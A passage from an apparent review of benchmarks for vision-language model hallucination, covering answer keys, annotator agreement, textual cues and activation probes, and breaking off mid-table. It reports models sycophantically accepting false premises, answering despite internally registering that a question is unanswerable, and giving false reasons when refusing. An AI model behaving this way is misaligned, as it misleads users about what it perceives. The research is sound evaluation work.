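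Mickus and colleagues asked whether errors written by people would be a better substitute. Their dataset, SHEEP, has 18,400 responses from five vision-language models and 1,600 written by people, in four languages. The human-written set began as 400 originals, which the team translated into the other three languages and corrected by hand. Writers imitated a language model's style and included one mistake that could be discovered from the image. It had to be of a set type: something invented, something misdescribed, misread text or a wrong count.

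Three annotators marked the errors in nearly every response. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on whether a response contained an error was 0.57 for human-written responses and 0.41 for randomly selected model responses. The deliberate mistakes in human-written responses seem clearer than the natural ones in model responses, which makes the answer key more reliable but may make the test easier. When Gemma3 classified the responses by error type, it was right for 66.4% of the human-written ones and for 45.9% to 57.4% of the model responses, depending on which model wrote them.

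Human-written errors were more useful for comparing detectors. Mickus and colleagues had ten models classify errors and correlated their scores on human-written responses with their scores on responses from each of the five source models. The correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.92, about as high as those between one source model and another. The ten models came from three model families, so the result may not hold for very different detectors. It is also stronger evidence for using human-written errors to rank detectors than for using them to predict absolute detection rates.

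SHEEP also mixes hallucinated questions with hallucinated answers. Some of its questions come from HaloQuest and have false premises. In one example, the question is what the black sheep is doing, and all three annotators marked "black sheep" in the response as invented. The mistake began with the question, so results for the whole dataset don't measure answer errors alone.

### Hard cases

An answer can be partly right. If a red sofa has white legs, "red" is a reasonable answer to a question about its colour, although a strict reader could ask for both colours. HumbleBench excludes such cases, including grey benches with red frames whose supposed answer was "Red", and a laptop that was both silver and white. This makes the answer key more reliable but leaves out a kind of judgement that users often need. Marking individual words can handle some partial errors better than judging the whole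 answer. If only the dog's colour is wrong in "a black dog on a red sofa", a model can reject just "black", whereas a yes/no judgement of the whole phrase has to be "no".

A right answer can also come with a false explanation. Suppose a model correctly says that the sofa is red but adds that it matches the curtains, when the photo shows no curtains. A multiple-choice test would record only the correct colour. SHEEP's annotators would mark the mention of curtains as an error, because they checked every claim in the response. Its writers could also deliberately put mistakes in remarks that the question hadn't asked for. Scoring the answer and the explanation separately avoids having to call the whole response right or wrong.

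The hardest wrong option to reject is one that is closer to the truth than the other wrong options. If the sofa is red and the options are orange, green, grey and "none of the above", a model may choose orange as the nearest match. *Seeing Across Views* (2025), a benchmark of scenes with robots, found that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 56% to 13% when "none of the above" became the right answer. According to the paper, models choose the option that looks closest to right instead of judging whether any option is correct.

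Choosing "orange" is a clear error if the instructions ask for a correct answer and the sofa is plainly not orange. The choice is harder to fault if the instructions ask for the best answer, or if some people would call the sofa orange. Asking the model first for the closest option and then whether that option is correct would show whether it misidentified the colour or chose orange as an approximation.

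## How expert judgement supplies the answer key

Every rejection test depends on an answer key, which records whether a model should accept or reject each item. Anyone can write the key for a photo of a dog on a sofa, but an image from inside the digestive tract or a diagram of a chemical reaction needs a specialist. Even specialists miss errors and disagree with each other.

Testers get hallucinated items in two ways. Natural errors are questions or answers that a model wrote and experts judged to be wrong. Planted errors are sound items that someone altered on purpose. A careful procedure has the same steps for both:

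| Step | Natural errors | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A model writes questions or answers about an image | A person or a model alters a sound question or answer |
| Verdict on the question | Experts decide whether the image supports it | Experts check that an altered question is now false, or that an unaltered one is sound |
| Verdict on the answer | If the question is sound, experts decide whether the answer is right | If only the answer changed, experts check that it is now wrong |
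| Stated reason | Experts write down what is wrong | Experts confirm that the alteration is the only fault |
| Disagreements | More experts decide, or the tester drops the item | The same |
| Matched sound item | Experts correct the error | The tester keeps the original |

Experts should reach their verdicts separately, before they see anyone else's. None of the benchmarks described below takes all of these steps.

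### Natural errors in medical reports

In *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models*, Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues built Gut-VLM, a dataset of medical reports with naturally occurring errors. They prompted ChatGPT-4 Omni to write a short report on each of 1,816 images of the digestive tract, covering 12 diagnostic questions about matters such as the number of polyps and any bleeding. Four gastroenterologists then marked the sentences that did not fit the image and corrected them, so each hallucinated sentence has a corrected version.

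Only 30.39% of ChatGPT's reports were fully correct. Another 67.84% mixed true and false sentences, and 1.7% had an error in every sentence. ChatGPT scores higher when answers are counted instead of whole reports. On the 366 test images, an automatic comparison found that the answers in its reports matched those in the corrected versions for 86% of the diagnostic questions.

The experts judged the answers but not the questions. Some of the 12 questions are about the colour and position of abnormalities, but 1,037 of the images show healthy tissue. Depending on its wording, such a question could have a false premise when paired with a healthy image, and the tags would not record it. Khanal and colleagues don't report how often the gastroenterologists agreed or how many errors they missed.

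The team used the tags to train models to find and correct ChatGPT's errors. A version of LLaVA-1.6-7B trained this way answered 90.89% of the diagnostic questions correctly, compared with 83.07% for a version trained only to write the corrected reports. But the first version learned to revise ChatGPT's reports, which already scored 85.99%. If it also started from those reports during the test, it improved on them by only about five points.

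### Poor questions and false questions

Experts can also judge questions that a model wrote, but a low rating doesn't make a question hallucinated. For *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write multiple-choice questions based on chemistry papers. Each question shows a molecule or a reaction and asks which visible feature best explains an observed effect. A judge model, GPT-5.2, scored 1,264 candidates from 1 to 5 on four qualities and rejected the 84 with an average below 4.

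Eight chemists then rated 60 of the rejected questions without knowing the judge's decision. Their average rating was 3.68, compared with 4.53 for 600 accepted questions. The judge's average rating for the 60 was also 3.68, although equal averages don't show that the judge and the chemists agreed on individual questions.

Most of the rejected questions were poor but not false. For 77% of them, the judge's lowest score was for whether the question required the picture. A chemist could answer these from the options or general knowledge. For another 20%, the lowest score was for ambiguity, typically because a second option was equally defensible. A model that answers such questions has not accepted a falsehood, so using them as hallucinated questions would penalise good answers.

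For the photo of the brown dog on the red sofa, "Do dogs have four legs?" is a poor test of vision because nobody needs the photo to answer it, but "yes" is still right, whereas any direct answer about the absent cat's collar would be wrong. Ambiguous questions are harder to classify. If there are two cushions on the sofa, "What colour is the cushion?" wrongly assumes that there is only one, but a model could still answer helpfully by describing both.

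Both kinds of fault appeared when Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, audited 600 automatically generated questions. The questions were about computer-drawn scenes from a collection called CLEVR, which comes with a list of every object and its position. The team could therefore check the key without experts, and the check flagged 138 questions:

- 21 had an answer that contradicted the scene
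- 93 referred to "the" object of some description when several objects matched
- 24 had more than one correct answer

Only 21 of the 138 therefore had a plainly false answer, but the team removed all 138. The check flagged 94 of the 150 questions about spatial relations and none of the 150 about counting, so the overall rate of 23% is not representative of either group.

A stated reason helps separate poor questions from false ones. Another part of VLM-UQBench uses VizWiz, a collection of photos and questions from blind people. Five crowdworkers had marked why people might answer each question differently, choosing from reasons such as a low-quality image, an invalid question or an answer that the image doesn't show. Wang and colleagues grouped the items by these votes, and three experts removed unclear cases. One group contained 122 distinct items that the image does not settle, 113 because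 the question was ambiguous and only 9 because the answer was missing from the image. Without the recorded reasons, a tester might have assumed that all 122 lacked information in the image.

### Planted errors and their sound counterparts

In *KnowHal*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 1,800 images, each with a different main subject. For every image, they produced four sound questions covering the subject's identity, its attributes, its relation to other things, and background knowledge about it. They paired each with a misleading question that contained a wrong attribute, an absent object, a wrong spatial relation or an invented action.

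Language models wrote much of the text, and three annotators checked it. The paper does not describe the annotators as subject experts. They checked that the sound questions were clear and had one correct answer, and that the misleading questions were logically consistent and worked as intended. An item stayed in the dataset only if all three approved it, after revision where necessary.

Reviewers audited 800 question-answer pairs and accepted 725 (90.6%) without revision. That figure combines sound and misleading questions. If the other 75 pairs all came from the 400 misleading questions, 19% of the misleading questions would have needed attention. Human review therefore seems worthwhile even when the automatic steps work well.

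Matched questions make it easier to interpret a failure. Doubao-Seed-2-Mini answered 85.0% of the sound questions correctly but only 37.1% of the misleading ones about the same images, so a general inability to understand the images can't explain most of its failures. Li and colleagues also combine the two accuracies:

Hallucination Proneness Score = 1 − (accuracy on misleading questions ÷ accuracy on sound questions)

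InternVL3.5-8B got a better (lower) score than Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, 38.4% against 43.0%, even though Gemini was more accurate on both the sound questions (86.6% against 54.1%) and the misleading ones (49.3% against 33.3%). InternVL scored better because its accuracy on sound questions was already low, which left less room for a drop.

Altering an item doesn't always make it false. Someone who replaces "dog" with "cushion" may not notice a cushion in the corner of the photo. HalLoc's crowdworkers did not accept every planted error as false. Experts therefore need to check planted errors too, and testers need a way to settle disagreements.

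Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, describe such a procedure for text-only medical tests. A language model planted falsehoods in conversations and in questions about case reports, then wrote criteria for grading the replies. In one example, the question asks for a tumour's "CRHI", an invented index, and under the criteria a good reply does not accept it as a standard measure. For each item, one of 60 physicians judged whether the criteria matched the planted falsehood, and another checked that judgement. If the criteria failed, the model wrote new ones. If the physicians disagreed, two more re-evaluated the item. The second judgement is the weak point, because that physician checked an existing verdict, and people may defer to a colleague's decision more readily than they would reach the same one alone.

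### Measuring agreement

Two experts who label items at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

As with SHEEP's agreement scores, a kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If two experts agree on 91% of items and each labels half of the items as hallucinated, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.82.

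Suppose the experts still agree on 91% of items, but each labels 90% of them as hallucinated. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. Kappa can therefore be low even when the experts rarely disagree, if nearly all the items belong to one class.

KnowHal's three annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.854 on 50 randomly chosen samples. This indicates high agreement, although 50 samples is a small basis for judging a dataset of 1,800.

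Chen and colleagues chose a different coefficient, Gwet's AC2, because the chemists gave most ChemExplain questions high scores. AC2 uses a different estimate of chance agreement, which in the second example above would be 0.18, giving a coefficient of 0.89 instead of 0.5. The chemists' average AC2 was 0.913, which can't be compared directly with the coefficient for KnowHal's annotators because the two are on different scales.

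High agreement also doesn't prove that the key is right, since experts can share a mistake. ChemExplain includes a more direct check, in which the eight chemists answered 600 accepted questions before they saw the evidence from the source papers. On average, each chose the key's answer 73.3% of the time, but at least five of the eight chose it on 94.0% of the questions. On 321 of the 414 questions that two or three chemists got wrong, their wrong choices differed. If the key had overlooked a second correct answer, they would probably have chosen the same alternative more often.

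One chemist also marked which questions fell outside his main research area. He got 94.1% right within it and 42.3% outside it; random guessing would score 25%. He may have been more likely to mark hard questions as outside his area, which would exaggerate the gap. Even so, the results are a reason to match experts to narrow topics and not to rely on one person's verdict.

### Wording that gives the answer away

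Even with a correct answer key, a test can be too easy. If hallucinated questions share some turn of phrase, a model can learn to reject them without looking at the image. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, measured such cues by training small classifiers on either the question's text alone or its image alone to predict whether the question was answerable. The tests contained similar numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so guessing would be right about half the time.

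On Unsolvable Problem Detection, the text classifier was right 90.17% of the time. It reached 99.84% on the part of that benchmark where the testers had deleted the correct option, presumably because the deletion left a shorter list. On the table questions in TUBench, another benchmark, the image classifier was right 99.67% of the time because the testers had made questions unanswerable by blanking out cells.

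Cues like these matter most for models trained on similar data, because a model new to the benchmark is unlikely to associate a short list of options with a missing answer.

Using the same question with both a fitting image and a wrong one removes the cue in the text. In the part of Unsolvable Problem Detection with mismatched images, the text classifier was right only 50.01% of the time, but the image classifier was right 74.71% of the time because the wrong images came from different sources. In KnowHal, the matched questions share an image instead, so the image gives no clue to which question is sound, but the wording still might.

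He and Chen built their own benchmark, VAD-R, to test whether models decline to answer without a hint that they may do so. They tried to remove cues in four steps:

1. A large model, Qwen3.5-122B, wrote questions about unedited photographs, with a reason for each label. After an initial quality check, 30,386 remained.
2. A text classifier predicted the labels, and the team kept roughly the third of the questions that it found hardest. This left 8,357, including 4,066 labelled unanswerable.
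3. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, compared each of the 4,066 with its photograph. The team kept the 926 that received a score of at least 0.8 out of 1.
4. The team added 926 answerable questions, for a total of 1,852.

In a final test, the text classifier was right 48.22% of the time. This is encouraging, but the team had selected the questions with a classifier of the same type, so a different type might still find cues.

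The third step removed 77% of the unanswerable candidates, perhaps partly because of the second. A text classifier does badly when a question's wording suggests one label and the answer key gives the other. Some of those questions are correctly labelled but misleadingly worded, and others have the wrong label. Keeping the hardest third therefore probably increased the share of mislabelled questions, which made a check against the image essential.

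However, a model did that check. One human expert then examined 100 of the 300 test questions, confirmed 93, found 6 wrong and called 1 borderline. The sample mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, so it doesn't give a separate error rate for the hallucinated ones.

### How the definition changes the label

Experts can label the same answer differently because they define "hallucinated" differently. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied this in text in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They had three language models answer 300 questions each, and a human annotator labelled all 900 answers. A second annotator labelled 300 of them, and agreement between the two annotators had a kappa of 0.808.

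The annotators counted an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference answer or made a specific false claim. Many automatic methods are effectively stricter, and count any claim that the reference answer doesn't support as a hallucination.

The definitions conflict when an answer adds a true detail. If the reference answer for the sofa is "red" and a model replies "red, with white legs", the stricter definition counts the reply as a hallucination even if the legs are white.

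Valjakka and colleagues gave both definitions to several judge models. The human annotator had labelled 51% of Mistral-7B's 300 answers as hallucinated. GPT-5.4 labelled 99% as hallucinated under the stricter definition and 59% under the factual one. Switching to the factual definition raised its kappa with the human labels from 0.021 to 0.619. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa rose only from 0.693 to 0.706, apparently because it had applied the stricter definition less literally than GPT-5.4.

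To test the explanation, the team removed the extra details from the answers. Under the stricter definition, the share of factually correct answers that the judge wrongly labelled as hallucinated fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The extra true details therefore seem to cause much of the difference, but not all of it.

These experiments involved no images, so the effect could be larger or smaller for vision-language models. Images also add another possible definition, because a claim such as "The sofa was made in Sweden" could be true even though nothing in the photo supports it. An expert who checks claims against the photo would reject it, while one who checks whether claims are true might accept it. Either rule can be reasonable, but the experts and any judge model need to apply the same one.

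### What mistakes in the key do to a score

Suppose a test contains 200 questions labelled as hallucinated, but 20 of them are sound. A perfect model rejects the 180 hallucinated questions and answers the 20 sound ones, so it scores 90%.

More generally, if e is the share of mislabelled questions,

measured rejection ratio = (1 − e) × r + e × f

where r is the share of truly hallucinated questions that the model rejects and f is the share of the mislabelled sound questions that it rejects.

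These mistakes can reverse a ranking. With e at 10%, a model that rejects 95% of false questions and 2% of sound ones scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 85.7%. A second model that rejects 92% of false questions and 40% of sound ones scores 86.8%. The second model is worse at both tasks but ranks higher, because the key counts some of its unnecessary rejections as correct.

A further problem with natural errors is that the key contains only the errors that experts caught. If 100 of 1,000 sentences from medical reports are false, the experts might find 80 and miss the 20 subtlest. A model that detects 80% of the errors they found but only 20% of those they missed catches 64 + 4 = 68 of the 100. The test would report a detection rate of 80%, because it counts only the 80 errors the experts found. The key marks the other 20 sentences as correct, so the 4 that the model rightly rejects would count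 as false rejections.

Requiring unanimous verdicts can strengthen this selection, because it also removes errors that only some experts noticed, which are likely to be hard for models too.

Testers can estimate how many errors their experts miss by secretly planting some in the material the experts review. If the experts find 45 of 50 planted errors, they have missed 10%. They probably miss a larger share of natural errors. In DetailVerifyBench, natural errors were much harder to detect than planted ones, at least for models.

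## Noticing an error and rejecting it

A tester can't tell from an answer key whether a model that rejected an item had detected the error, or whether a model that accepted one had missed it. For example, a model shown the photo of the dog on the red sofa and asked "What colour is the cat's collar?" might reject the question without noticing that there is no cat, or notice and answer anyway.

| Does the model detect that there is no cat? | Does it reject the question? | Possible response |
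|---|---|---|
| No | No | "Blue" |
| Yes | No | "Blue" |
| Yes | Yes | "I can't answer that" |
| No | Yes | "I can't answer that" |

If a question asks about a cat that isn't in the image, a model might answer "Blue" because it missed the cat's absence or because it detected the absence and answered anyway. "I can't answer that" might mean that the model found no cat, or only that it refuses most questions about small details. "There is no cat" is better evidence because it states the error, but a model that often denies that things are present would sometimes give that answer too.

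Researchers have tried to separate the four outcomes by asking follow-up questions, by examining the model's internal activations and by changing the prompt.

### Do follow-up questions reveal a motive?

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, used follow-up questions to explain why models accept errors. They borrowed two terms from psychology. Sycophancy is a tendency to give the answer a user seems to want, and authority bias is a tendency to believe a claim because an authority made it. Their benchmark, AIpsych, has 2,000 photos and 40,000 prompts, arranged in sets of four:

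1. A multiple-choice question describes an object as having both its real colour and a wrong one, then offers two correct positions for it. Ideally, the model picks neither.
2. The model gets the same question, followed by "Is there any mistake in the first question?"
3. The second prompt returns with an instruction not to be sycophantic.
4. The first question returns with "else" as an extra option.

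If the model falls for the trap in the first prompt, its answers about a mistake in the second and third prompts determine the label.

| Mistake? (second prompt) | Mistake? (third prompt) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Authority bias |
| No | Yes | Type I sycophancy |
| Yes | Yes | Type II sycophancy |
| Yes | No | Logical inconsistency |

These answers don't justify the labels, because a model that failed to see the wrong colour would also answer "no" twice, even without any special trust in the user. None of the four prompts changes who makes the claim. Testing for authority bias would require attributing the same false claim to an expert, a stranger and no one, and checking whether models accept it more often from the expert.

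A "no" followed by a "yes" is also ambiguous, because telling a model not to be sycophantic hints that there is something to object to. Using the same prompts with error-free versions of the questions would show how often the hint alone produces a "yes", but the sets contain no such versions.

Liu and colleagues treat "yes" twice as only a weak sign of sycophancy. The second and third prompts have no "else" option, so a model that reports the mistake and still picks a position may just be following the format. It may also be answering the sensible question that remains once the false detail is removed, as with the photograph that a user calls a Picasso painting.

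Even a model that chose "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin would receive each of the four labels 25% of the time. A model that said "no" 90% of the time regardless of the question would receive the authority bias label in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases.

The paper's overall reliability score has a related problem:

reliability = M × [1 − (Type I + 0.5 × Type II + authority bias)]

Here the three terms are the shares of cases with each label, and M is 1 when all of the model's responses are valid. The formula does not penalize logical inconsistency, so a model that always said "yes" and then "no" would get a perfect score.

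Liu and colleagues report that larger models show less authority bias and, in most cases, more sycophancy when the two types of sycophancy are combined. But Type II sycophancy requires the model to say that the question contains a mistake. If larger models were simply better at finding mistakes when asked, they would answer "yes" both times instead of "no" both times, and their scores would show less authority bias and more sycophancy.

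The team also surveyed 120 undergraduates, who spotted more traps than GPT-4o and showed less sycophancy but more authority bias. The team told them to answer on instinct and said there were no fixed answers. Students who read quickly and missed the wrong colour would also have received the authority-bias label.

Follow-up questions are still useful if the tester describes the result literally, for example as "accepted the premise, then reported a mistake when asked". But asking about mistakes may prompt the model to check something it had not checked before, so a later "yes" shows that it can find the error, not that it had found it when it first answered.

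### Comparing activations with responses

Researchers can examine a model's internals without asking it extra questions. *Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with omnimodal models, which process video and sound as well as text. It investigates whether a model that accepts a false premise has failed to detect the conflict or has detected it but failed to act on it.

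Their benchmark, IMAVB, has 500 film clips of one to five minutes. Each clip comes with two accurate questions, one about something visible and one about something audible, and a misleading version of each that changes one detail. In one clip, a man in a dark suit faces a younger man in a maroon shirt, and the question asks for the colour of a woman's dress. In the misleading version, the shirt is blue. Every question has four ordinary options and two reject options, "The visual detail in the question is incorrect" and its equivalent for audio. The team watched every clip to check all 2,000 questions, and edited 63 of them.

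| Model | Correct on standard visual questions | Rejected misleading visual questions | Rejected misleading audio questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| OLA | 71.0% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4% | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6% | 72.8% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 94.0% | 48.6% |

OmniVinci rejected misleading visual questions less often than the 16.7% expected from choosing among the six options at random, although it answered three quarters of the standard ones correctly. The order of the options doesn't explain this result, even though the reject options always came last in these tests. When the team shuffled the options, OmniVinci scored 71.0% on standard visual questions and 4.5% on misleading ones.

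A model with a low rejection rate may still have noticed the errors. The woman's dress is red whatever colour the man's shirt is, so "red" is a true answer to the rest of the question. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that rejection isn't the only acceptable response, but argue that the reject options always give a model a way to report the conflict. That is a fair point, but a model can have those options without having been told that reporting an error takes priority.

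To look for signs that the model detected misleading questions, the team trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a label from a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing an input). The probes used the activations just before the model began its answer to predict whether a question was standard or misleading. The team put all the questions about a clip in either the training set or the test set, so no probe was tested on a clip it had trained on.

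For OmniVinci, a probe distinguished standard visual questions from misleading ones with 80.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of that accuracy came from the wording, because a classifier that saw only the questions' text reached 73.4%. After the team removed from the activations whatever a numerical summary of the question's text could predict, a retrained probe still reached 78.9%. For the other models, with one exception, the figure was between 76.7% and 80.7%.

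This is moderate evidence that the activations reflect a conflict between the question and the picture. The margin over wording alone is only three to seven points, and the correction may have left some wording cues in place, because a classifier based on the same kind of text summary reached just 66.8%. The summary evidently missed cues that the word-based classifier could use. For audio, the corrected probes scored 65.0% to 69.5%, below the 71.4% that a classifier reached from the words alone, so the audio results don't show that the models detected anything in the sound.

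The exception is Baichuan-Omni-1.5, whose corrected probes were right at least 99.8% of the time using activations from the second layer. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to easily separable signals from the model's visual and audio encoders. But the standard and misleading versions of a question use the same clip, so those signals should be the same for both. An unintended difference in the inputs seems more likely. The team left this model out of some of its averages.

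### Asking the model directly

If a model has detected that the shirt isn't blue, a direct question should often reveal this. Nguyen and colleagues asked the eight open models whether the visual description in each question was accurate. In the published scores, the models rejected an average of 25% of the false descriptions and 18% of the true ones. OmniVinci rejected 32.0% of the false descriptions and 23.4% of the true ones.

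The two rates differ so little that it is hard to argue that these models usually recognised the error and only failed to report it. The prompt may be partly responsible, because the models also had to judge whether the scene described "actually appears", and a scene with one wrong shirt colour mostly does appear.

He and Chen found that asking models whether a question was answerable had a much larger effect. They tested models on VAD-R with only the photo and the question, and also with a prompt that asked, "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?"

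| Model | Declined to answer unanswerable questions | Judged unanswerable questions unanswerable | Judged answerable questions unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 0.0% | 60.3% | 25.8% |

On average, eight open models declined 11.4% of the time in the first condition and judged unanswerable questions correctly 78.0% of the time in the second. For three closed models, the averages were 16.3% and 94.9%. Claude-Haiku-4.5's 98.7% overstates its ability to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones, because it also called most answerable questions unanswerable. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-27B did well on both answerable and unanswerable questions, so a general bias towards "no" can't explain their results.

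However, the two prompts set different standards. Someone who can't make out a row of distant birds might reasonably answer "about twelve" when asked how many there are, and then agree that nobody could count them reliably. In VAD-R, where a question can have more than one label, 52% of the unanswerable questions concern something too small or blurred to make out, 44% something hidden from view, and only 9.5% something absent. The gap may therefore come partly from models guessing, as well as from their failing to act on errors they detect. Counting questions, which invite a guess, had some of the lowest rates. Every model tested answered at least 87% of the unanswerable questions when simply asked them.

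He and Chen also trained probes on two versions of Qwen2.5-VL. When the models received only the question, probes on the best layers separated answerable from unanswerable items with F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, of about 91% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. The models declined only 13.3% and 18.5% of the unanswerable test questions, respectively.

A further experiment suggests that the smaller model's activations contain information about whether a question is answerable even when the prompt doesn't ask for that judgement. The team found the direction in the activations that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions under the judgement prompt, then used it to score activations from the condition without that prompt. A randomly chosen answerable question scored higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one 90% of the time, nearly as often as with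 the judgement prompt (92%).

This is stronger evidence of a gap between recognition and response than IMAVB provides, because the probes and the direct questions agree and a classifier based on VAD-R's wording does no better than guessing. However, the evidence comes from two models in one family, and the team chose the best layers using the same 326 questions it used to score the probes.

### What a probe can and cannot show

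A successful probe shows that a simple rule can recover a label from the activations, but not that the model uses that information when it writes a response. The researcher supplies the labels and fits the rule, so the probe may pick out a pattern that plays no part in the model's processing.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that their probes separate misleading questions from standard ones but don't show that the model has located the wrong detail. The probes could work just as well with an activation pattern that represents "this question is unusual" as with one that represents "the shirt isn't blue".

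Testing the same classifier on a different kind of error can help distinguish these possibilities. One method He and Chen compared was a classifier that uses the scores a model assigns to each possible first word of its reply. With scores from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the classifier was right on 80.67% of VAD-R's questions. On TUBench, which includes geometry problems and tables with blanked-out cells, it was right on 50.30%, slightly worse than calling every question answerable. This shows that the classifier had not learned a general signal from VAD-R that the image fails to support a question.

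Changing the model's computation gives more direct evidence. When Nguyen and colleagues used a probe's output to raise the scores of the reject options, the models rejected more of the misleading questions, though seven of the eight also lost accuracy on standard questions. This shows that the activations contain information useful for rejecting errors, but not that the unmodified model was using it.

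A failed probe is also inconclusive. The information may be in another layer, at another point in the text, or in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

### Warnings, reasoning and explanations

Nguyen and colleagues also tested several prompt changes on IMAVB. Warning the eight open models that the premise might be wrong raised their average rejection rate for misleading visual questions from 19% to 28%, while accuracy on standard ones fell from 65% to 62%. The gain was concentrated in a few models. Qwen2.5-Omni's rejection rate rose from 16.0% to 40.8%, with a six-point loss of accuracy, whereas OmniVinci's rose from 6.6% to 13.8% with no loss.

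The paper concludes that the failure persists when the prompt changes. This is true of most of the models, but Qwen2.5-Omni improved substantially when given a simple warning, with a comparatively small loss of accuracy.

Step-by-step reasoning raised the same model's rejection rate on misleading visual questions to 39.4%, but lowered its accuracy on standard ones from 64.4% to 9.4%. The instructions were to check the premise before answering, which may have encouraged the model to find fault with standard questions too.

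Asking for an explanation produced the clearest case of a model rejecting descriptions without recognizing errors. When OmniVinci had to judge whether a visual description was accurate and explain its verdict in a sentence or two, it rejected 86.8% of the false descriptions but also 77.6% of the accurate ones.

### What counts as a rejection

A model can reject a hallucinated question by declining to answer (a refusal), stating what is wrong (a correction), or asking what the user meant (a clarification). In all three cases the model avoids accepting the false premise, but a scoring rule may count only one of them as a rejection. The table shows how a simple keyword rule, which counts any response containing "can't" as a rejection, scores four replies about the absent cat's collar.

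| Reply | Type | Does it accept the false premise? | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can't answer that. | Refusal | No | Rejection |
| There is no cat, only a dog. | Correction | No | Not a rejection |
| Do you mean the dog's collar? | Clarification | No | Not a rejection |
| Blue, though I can't see it well. | Answer | Yes | Rejection |

The rule gets three of the four wrong. More keywords would help with these examples but would create new mistakes. Adding "no", for instance, would flag the correction but would also wrongly flag "There is no doubt that it's blue". Keyword rules work best when the prompt restricts the model to a few fixed replies.

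With a reject option, evaluators don't have to interpret free text, but they can't tell refusal, correction and clarification apart. Models can also favour one reject option over another. On IMAVB's standard questions, where both reject options were wrong, Qwen3-Omni chose the visual one between 3 and 30 times as often as the audio one. If a model favours the visual option in this way, it will sometimes reject a visual error correctly without having noticed it.

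A judge model can read any reply, but which replies it counts depends on its instructions. In VAD-R, the judge decides whether a response refuses to answer because the image doesn't provide enough evidence. "I can't make out the number" clearly qualifies, but "There is no sign in the photo" is a correction, and a strict judge might not count it. This has little effect on VAD-R because few of its questions concern absent things, but the same instruction could badly undercount successes on a test of false premises.

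He and Chen also scored whether the model gave the right reason for declining. One method they tested detects questions that seem unanswerable and starts the reply with a fixed apology, leaving the model to complete the explanation. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the method chose correctly between answering and declining 81.33% of the time, but only 26.00% of its responses had correct content. Wrong answers to answerable questions also lower the second figure, so false explanations account for only part of the difference.

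A refusal can be correct but give a false reason. One question is about the number on a blue billboard that is too far away to read. The method with the fixed apology produced a refusal, but the reason given was that there was no billboard. A score based on refusals would count this as a success, although the user would come away with a false belief about the photo.

A model's explanation can help show whether it noticed an error, provided that someone checks the explanation. On IMAVB, MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave the right verdict on 52.1% of descriptions, but a judge model found the explanation wrong for nearly two thirds of those verdicts (33.2% of all descriptions). Qwen3-Omni gave a right verdict with a wrong explanation on only 1.9% of descriptions. These figures do not show how often the models recognised errors, because they cover accurate descriptions as well as false ones. The assessment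 was also not independent, because the judge model had written the questions.

### A correct "no" that doesn't come from the image

If a model rejects false claims because it sees that they are false, making the evidence easier to see should make it reject more of them. Nguyen and colleagues shortened each clip to the segment containing the answer. MiniCPM-o 2.6's accuracy on standard visual questions rose from 56.6% to 77.2%, so the shorter clips made the relevant content easier to find, but its rejection of misleading visual questions fell from 9.0% to 5.4%.

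The length of the original clips also had little effect on rejection. Average accuracy on standard visual questions was 75.6% for the shortest clips and 65.0% for the longest, while rejection of misleading questions stayed near 10%. Rates that low could not fall much, but one would still expect them to rise with shorter clips. They didn't, which suggests that many of the few correct rejections had little to do with what the clips showed.

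A model can correctly answer "no" from the wording of a question alone. It might reject "Is the sofa purple?" just because purple sofas are rare. Altering the photo so that the right answer changes, as in HallusionBench, would expose this.

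## How rejection ratios are defined and read

To score rejection, a tester needs four sets of items: hallucinated questions, sound questions that match them, hallucinated answers, and correct answers that match those. Each set gives one ratio:

- question-side rejection ratio = hallucinated questions rejected ÷ all hallucinated questions
- question-side false rejection ratio = sound questions rejected ÷ all sound questions
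- answer-side rejection ratio = hallucinated answers rejected ÷ all hallucinated answers
- answer-side false rejection ratio = correct answers rejected ÷ all correct answers

The false rejection ratios are necessary because a model can raise its rejection ratios by rejecting more of everything. A model that replies "There is no dog" to a sound question about the dog has falsely rejected the question, even though it didn't refuse to answer. Calling the red sofa green is a different mistake, which belongs in a separate accuracy figure.

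### Two invented models

Suppose a tester gives two models 200 items from each set.

| Set | Model A rejects | Model B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated questions | 60 (30%) | 150 (75%) |
| Sound questions | 20 (10%) | 140 (70%) |
| Hallucinated answers | 140 (70%) | 160 (80%) |
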